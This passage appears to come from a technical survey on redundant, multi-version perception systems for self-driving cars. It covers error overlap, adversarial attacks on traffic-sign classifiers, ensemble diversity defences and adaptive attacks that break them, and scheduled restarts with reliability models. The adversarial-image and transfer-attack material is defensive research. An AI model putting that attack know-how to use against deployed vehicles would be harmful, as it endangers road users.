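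Results from models trained on separately collected data answer the objection best. ResNet-50 and zero-shot ALIGN each have an accuracy of at most 76.5 per cent, but together they reached 83.4 per cent. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues started with BiT-1k, which has an accuracy of 82.9 per cent, and reached 86.7 per cent by adding only models below 77.5 per cent. A weaker model can therefore improve a stronger one if its training was different enough. ViT-G/14 alone was still more accurate than either combination, but it had trained on about three billion labelled images and may be too large for a car's computer.

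The objection also concerns only the quality of predictions, which is one of several reasons for having multiple versions. A system with a single large network has no disagreement to detect and no perception during a restart. Still, the objection means that three versions should be compared with the best single model that the same computing power could run, which is a harder test than comparing them with the best of the three.

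### Fog, darkness and unfamiliar objects

All the figures so far come from test images that resemble the training images. A car needs redundancy most when the images it sees differ from those it was trained on. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, tested networks on unfamiliar pictures, though not the kinds a car would meet. They used 160 line drawings, 160 black silhouettes, and 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Ten people and sixteen convolutional networks trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs sorted the pictures into 16 categories.

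Geirhos and colleagues measured error consistency, which is 0 when two observers' errors overlap only as much as chance predicts. The networks were more consistent with one another than people were with one another on all three kinds of picture. On the line drawings, DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18 had the highest consistency, 0.793, although they differ in both depth and wiring. On the pictures with conflicting texture, ResNet-50 scored 0.711 with CORnet-S, whose designers modelled it on the primate visual system. Pairs of people averaged 0.331 on the same pictures.

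Consistency between networks and people, however, was close to zero on the line drawings and the texture pictures. ResNet-50's average consistency with the human observers was 0.068 on the texture pictures. The networks' shared errors can't all be due to pictures that contain too little information, since people found different pictures difficult. On silhouettes, people were right 75 per cent of the time and the networks 54 per cent. The networks were all convolutional and all trained on ImageNet, and either could explain the overlap in their errors. None of the sixteen had learned from separately collected web data, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model like ALIGN would have made different errors on these pictures.

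At the same error consistency, two networks fail together much more often on unfamiliar images, because each makes more errors on them. Suppose two networks have an error consistency of 0.7. If each is wrong on 4 per cent of ordinary photographs, both are wrong on 2.8 per cent of them. If each is wrong on 46 per cent of silhouettes, as the average network was, both are wrong on 39 per cent.

Line drawings are a poor substitute for images of fog, and there is little evidence from real driving conditions. The steering experiment by Wu and colleagues included simulated fog and snow, but only three networks. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues cite a study of skin-disease images in which an ensemble with mixed training objectives and datasets did better on skin conditions absent from training. That agrees with their own results, but skin photographs don't lose contrast with distance as street scenes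 in fog do.

Versions that err independently within each kind of weather will not err independently over a whole year of driving. Suppose that two models are each wrong on 2 per cent of clear images and 30 per cent of foggy ones, and that their errors are independent within each condition. If one image in twenty is foggy, both models are wrong on about 49 images in 10,000. An engineer who had tested them only in clear weather would expect 4. An overlap measured on a general test set, such as the German traffic signs, is therefore of little use for predicting failures in fog or at night. The engineer has to measure the overlap separately in each condition, with enough images from each to count the shared errors.

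Classifiers limited to the same categories all err on objects outside them, which can be known without measurement. Any classifier restricted to the Cityscapes labels, for example, will mislabel a dog in the road, whatever its architecture or random seed. A voter could detect the disagreement if the versions choose different wrong labels, but only a version with other categories, or one that can report an obstacle without naming it, could handle the dog correctly.

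## Whether diversity helps against deliberately altered inputs

The overlap between two versions' errors on ordinary images shows how often they will fail together by chance. Two sign classifiers may both misread only one ordinary image in 10,000, which is reassuring for everyday driving, but an attacker who can alter a sign will search for an image that both misread and needs to find only one.

Most experiments limit how much the attacker can change each pixel. At a limit (written ε) of 0.03, no pixel's brightness changes by more than 3 per cent of the full range, and people often don't notice the difference. An attacker at the roadside would more likely use a sticker, which changes a few pixels a great deal, so these experiments test a simplified form of the threat.

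An attacker must make two versions choose the same wrong label to get it past a two-of-three vote. *Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) identifies the main security risk as altered images that push several models towards the same wrong class. If the wrong labels differ, the voter withholds its output, which may still be enough for an attacker who only wants the car to miss a stop sign.

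### Why altered images transfer

An image altered to fool one network often fools another, which researchers call transfer. An attacker without access to a car's networks can therefore train substitutes on similar data and use them to prepare altered images. *TRS* (2021), by researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and elsewhere, counts an image as transferring only if both models read the original correctly and both misread the altered copy. This excludes errors the models would have shared without the alteration.

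Nicolas Papernot and colleagues found in 2016 that images altered to fool one digit classifier could also fool a fundamentally different kind of classifier, so using a different architecture does not rule out this transfer. But in *Deep Neural Network Ensembles against Deception* (2019), ImageNet pictures altered to fool one classifier transferred poorly to the four members of an ensemble, especially when the attack aimed at a particular wrong label. The attack targeted only the one classifier, so the result is little evidence of how an ensemble would perform against an attacker who knows about it.

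Changing only the random seed gives almost no protection. In *DVERGE*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained three ResNet-20 networks in the ordinary way on the CIFAR-10 photographs and averaged their scores. This ensemble classified 93.9 per cent of unaltered images correctly, but only 0.1 per cent of images altered at ε = 0.02. They prepared the altered images on other ResNet-20 networks, without using the ensemble's weights. The test was strict, since an image counted as correct only if the ensemble classified all 30 altered copies of it correctly, but a real attacker may also have several attempts.

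Yang and colleagues attribute transfer to shared features, following work by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues. Images contain faint patterns that go with particular labels but mean nothing to a person. Networks learn these patterns because doing so improves accuracy, and networks trained on the same data tend to learn the same ones. A small change can then add the pattern of a wrong class to an image and mislead every network that uses that pattern. If this is right, shared training data matters more to transfer than shared architecture does.

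Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, give a geometric account. For any image, a network's gradient is the direction of change that increases its loss (its training penalty for a wrong answer) fastest. When two networks' gradients point the same way, a change that harms one tends to harm the other. This is compatible with the account based on shared patterns, because networks that use the same patterns should be sensitive to the same changes.

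### Training networks to have different weaknesses

Each account suggests a way to train an ensemble so that altered images don't transfer within it. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, started from the networks' outputs. Their method, adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), trains the networks together. All of them should give a picture of a dog the label "dog", but each should divide its remaining score differently, one between "frog" and "ship", say, and another between "truck" and "cat". A change that pushes one network towards "frog" is then less likely to push the others there too. The training loss is

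L = Σ cross-entropy − αH − β log det(MᵀM).

Each column of M holds one network's scores for the wrong labels, scaled to length 1. The determinant is 1 when these columns are at right angles and 0 when two of them are identical. H, the entropy of the averaged scores, keeps some score on the wrong labels so that the networks can differ in how they distribute it.

Pang and colleagues tested ADP with three ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10, against an attacker who had the networks' weights. They reported that ADP raised accuracy at ε = 0.01 from 23.4 to 48.4 per cent. On unaltered images, each network became slightly less accurate, but the ensemble's error rate fell from 6.78 to 6.56 per cent.

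Kariyappa and Qureshi penalised aligned gradients with a gradient alignment loss (GAL), log Σ exp(cos(gₐ, g_b)), where the sum runs over all pairs of networks and gₐ and g_b are the gradients of networks a and b. They tested it only against an attacker who knew the architecture and the training data but not the weights. For five ResNet-20 networks at ε = 0.03, accuracy under the most damaging attack rose from 8.6 to 50.0 per cent, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 88.9 to 84.0 per cent.

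DVERGE targets the shared patterns directly. During training, it slightly alters an image, such as a picture of a ship, until one network's internal features resemble those it computes for a picture of a dog. The other networks must then learn to label the altered picture "ship", which discourages them from using the same pattern. In the resulting three-network ensemble, 3 to 6 per cent of the images that fooled one network also fooled another. Yang and colleagues put this rate at 60 to 70 per cent for ADP, and over 80 per cent between two of the three GAL networks.

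*TRS* showed why misaligned gradients aren't enough to prevent transfer. A gradient describes a network only very close to an image. Two networks' decision boundaries can be at right angles almost everywhere and still lie so close together that a small change crosses both. The TRS method therefore also makes the networks smooth, so that the gradient changes little between nearby images. For smooth networks, *TRS* proved that the probability of transfer is at least C − k√(1 − S), where S is the lowest cosine similarity between the two gradients and C and k are positive constants. It also proved an upper bound showing that transfer is low between smooth networks with perpendicular gradients. In the paper's own tests, TRS did better than six other ensemble methods against eight attacks with full access to the networks.

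### What remained when the attacker knew the defence

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), by Florian Tramèr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, re-evaluated the ADP networks that Pang and colleagues had released. At the same ε of 0.01, accuracy fell from the reported 48.4 per cent to zero. The original tests had stopped searching before they found the most harmful changes, so the reported accuracy came more from a weak search than from strong networks.

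Tramèr and colleagues also broke two other ensemble defences. The first trained each network on a different yes-or-no task so that their combined outputs would act as an error-correcting code. Its accuracy at ε = 0.031 fell from a reported 57 per cent to under 5 per cent. The second, EMPIR, is close to N-version programming because it takes a majority vote among three networks that store their numbers at different precisions. Its accuracy under attack was 1.5 per cent at the same ε.

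Yang and colleagues compared ADP, GAL and DVERGE with adversarial training, which trains networks on images altered to fool them. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images that ensembles of three networks classified correctly, with ε = 0.03 for the altered images.

| Training method | Unaltered images | Attacker uses ordinary substitutes | Attacker uses substitutes trained with the same defence | Attacker has full access |
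|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.9 | 0 | – | 0 |
| ADP | 92.8 | 0 | 1.4 | 0 |
| GAL | 88.3 | 39.8 | 13.8 | 0 |
| DVERGE | 91.3 | 51.0 | 23.8 | 2.2 |
| Adversarial training | 77.2 | 73.2 | – | 48.2 |
| DVERGE with adversarial training | 81.4 | 75.3 | – | 44.1 |

DVERGE's 2.2 per cent is compatible with its low transfer rate, because the transfer rate covers only images altered to fool one network, whereas an attacker with full access can look for images that fool the whole ensemble. Such images nearly always existed within ε = 0.03, although they were rare among the images that fooled a single network. A low transfer rate therefore doesn't show that an informed attacker will fail, and neither does a low overlap on ordinary images.

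More networks help somewhat. With eight DVERGE networks, the figures for the three kinds of attacker rise to 65.0, 32.0 and 10.7 per cent. Even these may be too favourable, because Yang and colleagues used only one type of attack for the attacker with full access. They checked that a longer search made little difference, but Tramèr and colleagues had needed a second type of attack to reduce ADP's accuracy to zero.

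Adversarial training protects much better against attackers with full access to the networks, but it greatly reduces accuracy on ordinary images. Adding DVERGE to it restores some of that accuracy but weakens the protection. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that DVERGE needs adversarial training against attackers with full access, and ordinary computer security to keep the networks' details secret. A car maker can't count on secrecy for long, since every car it sells contains the networks. Later work combines the approaches. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes ensembles that add adversarial training against a range of publicly available models, and *Two is Better than One* (2025) builds on ADP, GAL and DVERGE to make compact ensembles.

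### Safety-weighted voting on traffic signs

Gao and colleagues relied on the voting rule rather than training their three traffic-sign networks (AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0) to have different weaknesses. They based the voting weights on risk scores from failure modes and effects analysis, an engineering method that lists the ways a system can fail and ranks them by probability and severity. Their list has eight entries, including a blocked camera and a late output, but the scores depend on only one, mistaking one sign for another. For instance, AlexNet made 45 severe and 155 minor errors on 6,315 unaltered images. Each severe error counts as ten minor ones, so AlexNet's risk score is (450 + 155)/6,315, or 0.096.

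They tested the system against FGSM, which alters an image in a single step, and PGD, which uses repeated small steps and is usually far more damaging. Converting their percentages for ε = 0.03 into numbers of images, out of 6,315, gives:

| System | Wrong, unaltered | Wrong, FGSM | Wrong, PGD | Severe errors, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 361 | 445 | 3,353 | 539 |
| VGG16 | 168 | 221 | 2,730 | 195 |
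| EfficientNetB0 | 116 | 169 | 2,812 | 118 |
| Two of three, AlexNet breaks ties | 133 | 148 | 2,416 | 338 |
| Weighted voting | 116 | 138 | 2,479 | 62 |
| Weighted soft voting | 104 | 117 | 2,387 | 48 |

Gao and colleagues base their conclusion that the three-version system is markedly more robust than a single model on a comparison with AlexNet, the weakest network. Under PGD, weighted soft voting made 29 per cent fewer errors than AlexNet and 13 per cent fewer than VGG16, the best network under that attack, but it still misclassified 38 per cent of the signs. It reduced severe errors more clearly, making 48 compared with EfficientNetB0's 118. Plain two-of-three voting made 338 severe errors, more than either of the two better networks, probably because the networks disagreed more often under PGD and AlexNet supplied the label when they did.

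Even the comparison with the best network is doubtful. On unaltered images, weighted voting again gives exactly the same results as EfficientNetB0. The two should also match on the same altered images, but under PGD weighted voting made 333 fewer errors than EfficientNetB0. The voting systems were apparently tested on different altered images from the single networks, perhaps images made to fool another network. If so, the only benefit of combining the networks is the further 92 errors that weighted soft voting avoided compared with weighted voting.

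Gao and colleagues don't specify whether the attacker knew all three networks or the voting rule. In their earlier split of the images, EfficientNetB0 had a weight of 0.573, more than half the total, so an attacker who knew the weights could ignore the other two networks under weighted voting. Under weighted soft voting, EfficientNetB0 alone would decide the outcome whenever it gave a wrong label a score above about 0.87. The weights reflect errors on ordinary images, and giving most of the weight to the network that is safest on those images also lets an attacker target only that network.

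The PGD attack was probably much weaker than the strongest possible attack. A larger ε permits every change that a smaller one does, so a thorough search would lower accuracy at least as much. But on ArTS, the other set of traffic signs, EfficientNetB0's accuracy rose from 92.14 to 92.21 per cent when ε increased from 0.03 to 0.05. The attack used ten steps, as did the PGD test that produced ADP's original figure of 48.4 per cent. On ArTS at ε = 0.03, two-of-three voting was right 90.98 per cent of the time, compared with 92.14 for EfficientNetB0 alone and 93.07 for weighted soft voting.

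### Second images and separate sensors

Giving one network several copies of the same image is the simplest form of input diversity, but an attacker who knows about it can easily allow for it. Tramèr and colleagues examined a defence called mixup inference, which blends the image with up to 15 other pictures and averages the network's outputs. At a perturbation size (ε) of about 0.03, the network classified 42.5 per cent of altered images correctly without the blending. The defence's developers reported about 57 per cent with it, against an attack they had adapted to the defence. When Tramèr and colleagues took the blending fully into account in their attack, accuracy was 43.9 per cent, almost the same as without the defence.

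If a car has two cameras, a sticker placed on a stop sign to fool its networks appears in both views. The sticker must already work at changing distances and angles as the car approaches, so a second camera mounted slightly to one side may not make the attack much harder. The second camera helps more if the attacker interferes with only one camera or its data. Neither waiting for another image nor restarting the networks removes the sticker.

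A sticker can change how a van looks to a camera without changing its shape or distance, so a lidar detector may still report something solid in the road. The lidar network also learns from different data, so it is less likely to share the patterns that explain why attacks transfer between camera networks. To deceive both sensors, an attacker needs an object whose surface misleads the camera network and whose shape or material misleads the lidar network. Lidar offers less protection against altered traffic signs, because distance measurements are of little use for checking the number on a speed limit sign.

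The car's protection depends on the rule that combines the sensors. If the car brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle, an attacker must deceive both to hide a van but only one to cause needless braking. If the car requires both sensors to agree, the reverse holds. If a single network merges the camera and lidar data, there are no separate outputs to compare, and a strong enough disturbance in one sensor's data might change the merged result.

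DVERGE's results also suggest that tests of a car with both a camera and lidar have to let the attacker design one object against both networks and the rule that combines them. Objects designed to fool only the camera network will probably leave the lidar network unaffected and make the pair look safe.

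## What restarting a perception component can repair

Engineers developed restarts for problems that build up inside a running program. Restarts can't correct errors with an outside cause, such as a sticker on a stop sign. The value of adding rejuvenation to voting depends on how many of a perception module's problems build up as it runs.

### Software ageing

*An Empirical Study on Software Aging of Long-Running Object Detection Algorithms* (Pietrantuono, Cotroneo and colleagues) defines software ageing as the progressive increase in a program's failure rate as it runs. Langner and Andrzejak (2013) cite an estimate that the bugs that cause it, such as memory leaks, make up about 1 per cent of the malfunctions found in large open-source projects, but they rank these bugs among the most costly.

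A restart clears the leaked memory but doesn't fix the bug, so the leak begins again at once. Rejuvenation therefore differs from repair, which corrects the program, from updating, which installs a different program, and from retraining, which changes the model's weights. Machida distinguishes software ageing from "model aging", in which accuracy falls because the inputs have changed since training. If a country redesigns its road signs, a restart reloads the same outdated weights, and only retraining on the new signs will help. He compares two policies, retraining constantly on new data and retraining only after performance has dropped.

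### Deciding when to restart

Scheduled restarts need only a clock. Reactive restarts usually rely on a watchdog, a timer that restarts the module if the module stops resetting it. *Software Fault Tolerance for Cyber-Physical Systems via Full System Restart* (Jagtap, Abdi and colleagues, 2018) calls a reactive restart "revival" and reserves "rejuvenation" for restarting components that still work.

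A warning sign can also trigger a restart, such as free memory falling below a threshold or a trend that predicts a crash. In a voting system, disagreement among the modules can be another warning sign. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* suggests that a supervisor could restart a module that the others repeatedly outvote.

This test would be slow for the traffic-sign networks. A healthy network misread about 6 per cent of signs on average, and the deliberately damaged ones misread 24 per cent. Over 50 unrelated signs, that is about 3 errors compared with 12, a clear difference. But successive images of one sign mostly give the same result, so the supervisor would need dozens of different signs. It would also miss errors that the other modules share, and it would have no warning of an intruder who falsified the output only once, at a chosen junction.

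### Ageing in machine-learning software

Pietrantuono and colleagues looked for ageing in 24 runs of at least 12 hours each, using five detection algorithms and four implementations. The number of images processed per second fell in 13 runs and rose in 7, and the average loss over 12 hours was only 0.015 images per second. Memory was a bigger problem, as the use of swap space (disk space an operating system uses when memory runs short) rose in 23 of the 24 runs.

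The software library mattered more than the algorithm. With the GluonCV library, the YOLO detector's use of swap space trended upward by 12 and 16 gigabytes over 12 hours on the two image sets. With ONNX, the trends were 0.1 gigabytes and zero. Pietrantuono and colleagues ran each combination only once, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

In *Software Aging in a Real-Time Object Detection System on an Edge Server*, Watanabe, Machida and colleagues (2023) ran YOLOv5 on Raspberry Pi computers for ten days. With the largest images, free memory fell almost to zero and the computers began using swap space heavily after about 200 hours. The likely cause was a default setting that saves every processed image. With this setting off, the computers used no swap space, and free memory fell no faster than on a computer that wasn't running the detector.

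The saved images also filled the 32-gigabyte storage card. The detector kept running at the same speed, but a separate monitoring program stopped because it could no longer write to its log. This happened after an average of 115 hours with the largest images and 24 with the smallest, because the computer processed small images faster and saved more of them. Changing one setting was a better remedy than restarting the detector, which would have released its memory but left the saved images on the card.

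A third experiment tested servers for language models, which run on much the same kind of graphics processors and software as perception networks. In *Characterizing Software Aging in GPU-Based LLM Serving Systems*, Cotroneo and Cukic (2026) ran six server configurations for 36 hours each. All six leaked memory. The three main configurations leaked between 1.8 and 157 kilobytes an hour, or roughly 1 to 110 megabytes a month. Memory use on the graphics processor itself did not grow, and users would not have noticed any slowdown. Because all the configurations used the same model, Cotroneo and Cukic attributed the leaks to the software around it. One server leaked faster when it had less work, which suggests that its leak depended more on elapsed time than on the number of requests.

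These experiments measured memory and speed, not whether the outputs were correct. They suggest that perception software could slow down or crash after days of continuous use, but they are not evidence that its labels would become less accurate. The slowdown would matter mainly for robots and vehicles that run for days without being switched off. Wen and colleagues restart components every 300 seconds by default, far more often than these problems require, since they took hours or days to develop. Such frequent restarts would have to be justified by the threat of intruders and corrupted memory.

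### What a clean copy replaces

A restart undoes changes to the running module, provided the stored copy is clean and the cause doesn't return. Applied to the problems a perception module can have, this gives:

| Problem | After a restart | Lasting remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked memory | Gone, but builds up again | Correct the program |
| Flipped bit in the running copy's weights | Gone | None needed for that flip |
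| Memory cell stuck at one value | Still there, though the weights may land elsewhere | Replace or bypass the cell |
| Intruder only in the running process | Gone, but may return | Close the security hole |
| Altered weights in storage | Reloaded with the module | Restore a protected original |
| Learned mistake or poisoned training data | Still there | Correct the data and retrain |
| Altered sign in view | Still there | Remove or replace the sign |

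If an adversarial input is a sticker on a sign, its effect ends when the car has passed the sign, whether or not the perception module restarts. Mendonça and colleagues therefore overstate what a restart can repair when they include adversarial inputs among the attacks that put a module into the compromised state, from which a restart returns it to health. Wen and colleagues also count adversarial inputs as threats, but they say that rejuvenation works against only some faults and attacks, such as flipped bits and framework vulnerabilities.

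Whether a restart removes an intruder depends on how much of the computer restarts. If the intruder has moved from the perception module into the operating system, restarting the module's process leaves the intruder in place, with access to every other module on that system. The stored copy of the weights also needs protection. Read-only storage would protect it, but car makers send software updates over the air, so they need to be able to change the weights without letting an attacker do the same.

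### Flipped bits and error-correcting memory

Wen and colleagues replaced a single weight in the first layer of each of their traffic-sign networks with a random value between −10 and 30. AlexNet's accuracy fell from 96.0 to 75.5 per cent, LeNet's from 93.0 to 75.1 and ResNet50's from 92.1 to 77.2.

These results don't show how often a random fault would be this harmful, because Wen and colleagues chose the random seeds to give the three networks similarly reduced accuracy. The inserted values also differ from those a flipped bit usually produces. In the common 32-bit format, flipping one bit of a weight between −2 and 2 normally gives another number in that range or, if the flip hits the top bit of the exponent, an extremely large number. Nine tenths of the range from −10 to 30 is outside −2 to 2 but far smaller than those extreme values. The experiment therefore resembles an intruder overwriting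 a weight more than a particle striking the memory.

Only one of a weight's 32 bits can make it astronomically large when flipped. Another 23 hold the fraction, and flipping one of those changes the weight by less than a factor of two. A random flip in one of millions of weights will therefore often have little effect, although the proportion of flips that change an output depends on the network. Neither Wen and colleagues nor Mendonça and colleagues measured how often bits flip in a car's computer, and without that rate nobody can calculate how many wrong outputs restarts would prevent.

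Error-correcting memory deals with flipped bits more directly than restarting does. A common design stores 8 check bits with every 64 bits of data, which lets it correct any single flipped bit and detect any two. It corrects the bit when the processor reads the data, before the network uses the weight. If three modules restarted in turn, one every 300 seconds, a flipped bit would remain for 450 seconds on average, and the network would process 13,500 images in that time at 30 images a second.

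A network's weights normally stay fixed while the car is driving, so any difference from the stored copy is a fault. A background program can compare their checksums (short numbers calculated from the data) and reload the weights only if the checksums differ.

Neither error-correcting memory nor a checksum comparison fully protects against an intruder. Error-correcting memory accepts false weights as valid data if they are written in the ordinary way, and an attacker who flips several bits in the same word may defeat the correction. A checksum comparison must run outside the module, where the intruder can't falsify it, and it covers the weights but not the program's other memory. The case for restarting is therefore strongest when the threat is an intruder or corruption that no check covers.

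### Proactive recovery from intruders

Researchers in distributed computing use scheduled restarts, known as proactive recovery, to protect services that run on several computers, called replicas. A replica can behave arbitrarily, which is called a Byzantine fault, for instance when an attacker makes it give different answers to different recipients. Scheduled restarts limit how long an attacker can control any one replica, which makes it harder to control enough of them at once to determine the result.

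Healthy replicas have to restart too, because nobody can reliably tell which ones are compromised. The perception designs inherit this feature. Wen and colleagues' mechanism chooses a module at random for each scheduled restart. With three modules and one restart every 300 seconds, a compromised module waits 12.5 minutes on average for its restart, but it has a 2 per cent chance of missing ten restarts in a row and staying compromised for at least 50 minutes. Restarting the modules in turn would guarantee that each restarts every 15 minutes, but the attacker could predict the restart times.

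Restarting also requires extra replicas. Suppose that f replicas may be compromised and r may be restarting, out of n in total, and that the service acts when q replicas agree. It has to keep working without the compromised and restarting replicas, so

n − f − r ≥ q.

Two groups of q replicas must never approve conflicting answers. To prevent this, any two groups must have at least one honest replica in common, which means sharing at least f + 1 replicas. Two groups of q out of n share at least 2q − n, so

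2q − n ≥ f + 1.

Together these conditions give n ≥ 3f + 2r + 1, and with the smallest such n, q = 2f + r + 1. If one replica may be compromised while another restarts, the service needs six replicas, four of which must agree. Without restarts, it would need four replicas, three of which must agree. Mendonça and colleagues take the requirement of six replicas and four matching outputs from work on Byzantine faults and use it for their six-version perception system.

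A perception system with one trusted voter could use fewer modules, because a compromised module can give the voter only one output per image and so can't send conflicting outputs to different recipients. If all the uncompromised modules agreed on the correct output, f + 1 matching outputs would be enough. This requires n ≥ 2f + r + 1, or four modules for f = r = 1. Wen and colleagues' system has only three. While one restarts, the other two may be a compromised module and a healthy one, and the voter can't determine which is correct.

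Both calculations assume that uncompromised replicas all give the correct answer. Healthy networks also make mistakes, though, and adding replicas to protect the vote from an intruder doesn't make each network more accurate. When one module in the six-version system is restarting and a compromised one gives a wrong label, the other four must all be right to produce four matching correct labels. If each had the traffic-sign networks' average error rate of 6.3 per cent, all four would be right on 77 per cent of images if their errors were independent, and on 94 per cent if they always erred together.

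An intruder who got in through a security hole can use the same hole again after the restart. Wen and colleagues therefore suggest changing the module at each restart, for instance by loading a different model that runs in a different framework. An attack on a PyTorch vulnerability would probably fail against a replacement that doesn't use PyTorch. However, changing the model can reduce accuracy. Replacing AlexNet with ResNet50 would have nearly doubled the errors on the traffic-sign test, from 504 to 998. Wen and colleagues also mention diversifying the module by rearranging where the program sits in memory. This forces the attacker to adapt the exploit but doesn't change what the network has learned.

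### The cost of an absent module

Wen and colleagues estimate that a module takes half a second to restart. At 30 images a second, it misses 15, and a car travelling at 100 km/h covers about 14 metres in that time. With one restart every 300 seconds, one of the modules is unavailable about 0.17 per cent of the time.

The half-second restart time is an estimate, not a measurement. To restart, a module has to start its process, load the framework, copy the weights into the processor's memory and prepare to receive images. If the whole computer restarts, the operating system and sensors must start as well. During a five-second restart, the camera would capture 150 images and the vehicle would travel 139 metres. With the same schedule, one module would be absent for 1.7 per cent of the time.

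A restarted module may not be fully useful immediately. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* points out that a classifier that treats each image separately can start afresh with the next one, whereas a system with memory has to recover its state. For example, a module that tracks a cyclist from image to image needs several images after a restart to estimate the cyclist's speed again. It could copy the track it held before the restart, but that might bring back the corruption that the restart was meant to remove. Copying the track from another module would avoid this, but the restarted module would then repeat any error in that track.

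A standby copy could remove most of the gap. The computer would load a clean copy while the old one was still running, let the new copy process images until it had built up its own tracks, and then switch the voter to the new copy's output. This requires enough spare memory and computing power for one more network. The standby has to be isolated from the module it replaces, or the intruder could move into the standby before the switch. The computer should load the standby shortly before the switch, because a copy that has been waiting for hours has had time to accumulate faults.

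### Restarts in physical control systems

Some of the best practical evidence for restarting safety-critical machines comes from control systems, in which a computer reads sensors and drives motors. *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (Abdi, Chen and colleagues, 2017) relies on the inertia of physical systems. Even an attacker with full control of the computer needs time to drive a machine from a safe state into a dangerous one, so restarting soon enough can prevent damage.

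In this design, the computer restarts from read-only storage with its network and debugging connections switched off. A simple safety controller then steadies the machine while another program calculates how long the computer can run before its next restart. The calculation assumes that an attacker takes over immediately and stays in control until the next restart is complete. The machine must stay within its safety limits throughout and end in a state from which the safety controller can recover. If no restart time meets these conditions, the connections stay off until the safety controller has moved the machine further from danger.

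Once the program has found a safe time, it sets a separate hardware timer. The connections then come back on and the normal controller takes over. The timer accepts only one setting after each restart, so an intruder can't postpone the next restart.

Abdi and colleagues tested the design against several emulated attacks on a laboratory helicopter with three degrees of freedom and on a simulated warehouse heating system. Restarts hardly interfere with heating a warehouse, whose temperature changes slowly, but they interfere more with an unstable machine such as an aircraft, which needs more frequent restarts.

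Jagtap and colleagues addressed software faults rather than attacks, using only one processor. A complex controller, which may be a neural network, issues commands, and a decision module checks each one. If a command could lead to danger, the processor uses one from a simpler, formally verified controller. During a restart the motors hold the last command, so every command must be safe both for the next control cycle and for a complete restart after it. A longer restart leaves fewer states in which such a command exists, and for some machines there may be none. Jagtap and colleagues tested the design on an inverted pendulum and a laboratory helicopter, injecting faults into both the applications and the operating system. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) studies the related question of when a computer can restart and still complete its tasks on time.

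A car in traffic leaves much less time. An attacker who controlled the steering and could accelerate the car sideways at 5 metres per second squared would move it half the width of a 3.5-metre lane in about 0.84 seconds. With a half-second restart, the computer could run for only about a third of a second before it had to restart again. An attacker who controls only one perception module has less power, because the other modules can outvote it and the planner still chooses the steering angle.

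Abdi and colleagues' guarantee also depends on sensors that report the machine's true state. They assume the attacker can't physically tamper with the sensors, and they exclude jamming. The helicopter's state consists of quantities that instruments can measure directly, such as angles and speeds. A car's state includes the pedestrian ahead and the colour of the traffic light, which the perception system itself has to detect. If its networks have misread the scene, a safe restart time calculated from their output may be wrong too.

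## Reliability models and driving simulations that combine the two

Whether scheduled restarts help a voting system depends on how quickly its modules become faulty and how many are faulty at once. Mendonça, Machida, Völp and Wen estimated the effect with mathematical models and tested it in a driving simulator.

### The Petri-net model

A Petri net consists of places, tokens that sit in the places, and transitions that move tokens from one place to another. Wen and colleagues have one place for each condition a module can be in (healthy, compromised and non-functional) and one token for each module. A three-version system starts with three tokens in the healthy place. By default, tokens move as follows:

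- From healthy to compromised after a random time that averages 1,523 seconds.
- From compromised to non-functional after a random time that also averages 1,523 seconds.
- From non-functional back to healthy after half a second on average. This is the reactive restart.
- From healthy or compromised into a scheduled restart when a clock fires, every 300 seconds. The module is absent for half a second on average and comes back healthy.

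The clock selects a module at random for each scheduled restart. Reactive restarts take precedence, and a scheduled restart waits while any module is non-functional. This kind of model is called a "deterministic and stochastic Petri net" because the clock runs at fixed intervals while the other times follow exponential distributions.

With an exponential distribution, a module that has run for ten hours is no more likely to become compromised in the next second than one that has just started. Restarting a healthy module therefore has no benefit in this model, and restarts help only when they happen to reach a compromised module.

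Software for solving such nets gives π, the share of time that the system spends in each state in the long run. A state is a count of healthy, compromised and non-functional modules. Each state also has a reliability R, which Wen and colleagues calculate from the error rate of a healthy module (p = 0.063), that of a compromised one (p′ = 0.240) and the error overlap (α = 0.370), all from their traffic-sign experiment. The expected reliability is the weighted sum

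E[R] = Σ π × R.

### One module, worked by hand

Without scheduled restarts, a single module spends an average of 1,523 seconds healthy, then 1,523 seconds compromised, then half a second restarting. Its reliability is 0.937 when healthy and 0.760 when compromised. Because it spends about half its time in each of these two states, its overall reliability is the average of the two, 0.848, which matches the published figure.

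If the module restarts every 300 seconds, it begins each interval healthy. The probability that it is compromised t seconds later is (1 − e^(−2t/1523))/2, if the half-second repairs are treated as instantaneous. This probability averages 8.7 per cent over the 300 seconds. The reliability is then 0.913 × 0.937 + 0.087 × 0.760, or 0.922. Subtracting the time lost to restarts gives 0.920, which again matches the published figure.

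The example's default figures understate the benefit of scheduled restarts if an intruder can keep a compromised module from crashing. In the model, such a module crashes after about 25 minutes on average, which triggers a reactive restart and cures it. But Wen and colleagues expect an intruder to keep the module responding. If it never crashed, a module without scheduled restarts would end up permanently compromised, with a reliability of 0.760, while scheduled restarts would still keep reliability at about 0.919.

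The model overstates the benefit of restarting a module when an intruder can return quickly. It assumes that the attacker needs another 1,523 seconds on average after every restart, even if the same security hole is still open. Wen and colleagues justify this delay by the time it takes to adapt the exploit to a rearranged memory. If that took only ten seconds on average, a module restarted every 300 seconds would be healthy about 3 per cent of the time, so the restarts would achieve almost nothing.

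### Four versions compared with six

Mendonça and colleagues published the first of these models in 2023. In their model, a four-version system without scheduled restarts had an expected reliability of 0.823, and a six-version system with scheduled restarts reached 0.935. The difference is 11 percentage points, or about 13 per cent in relative terms, which is the figure they report.

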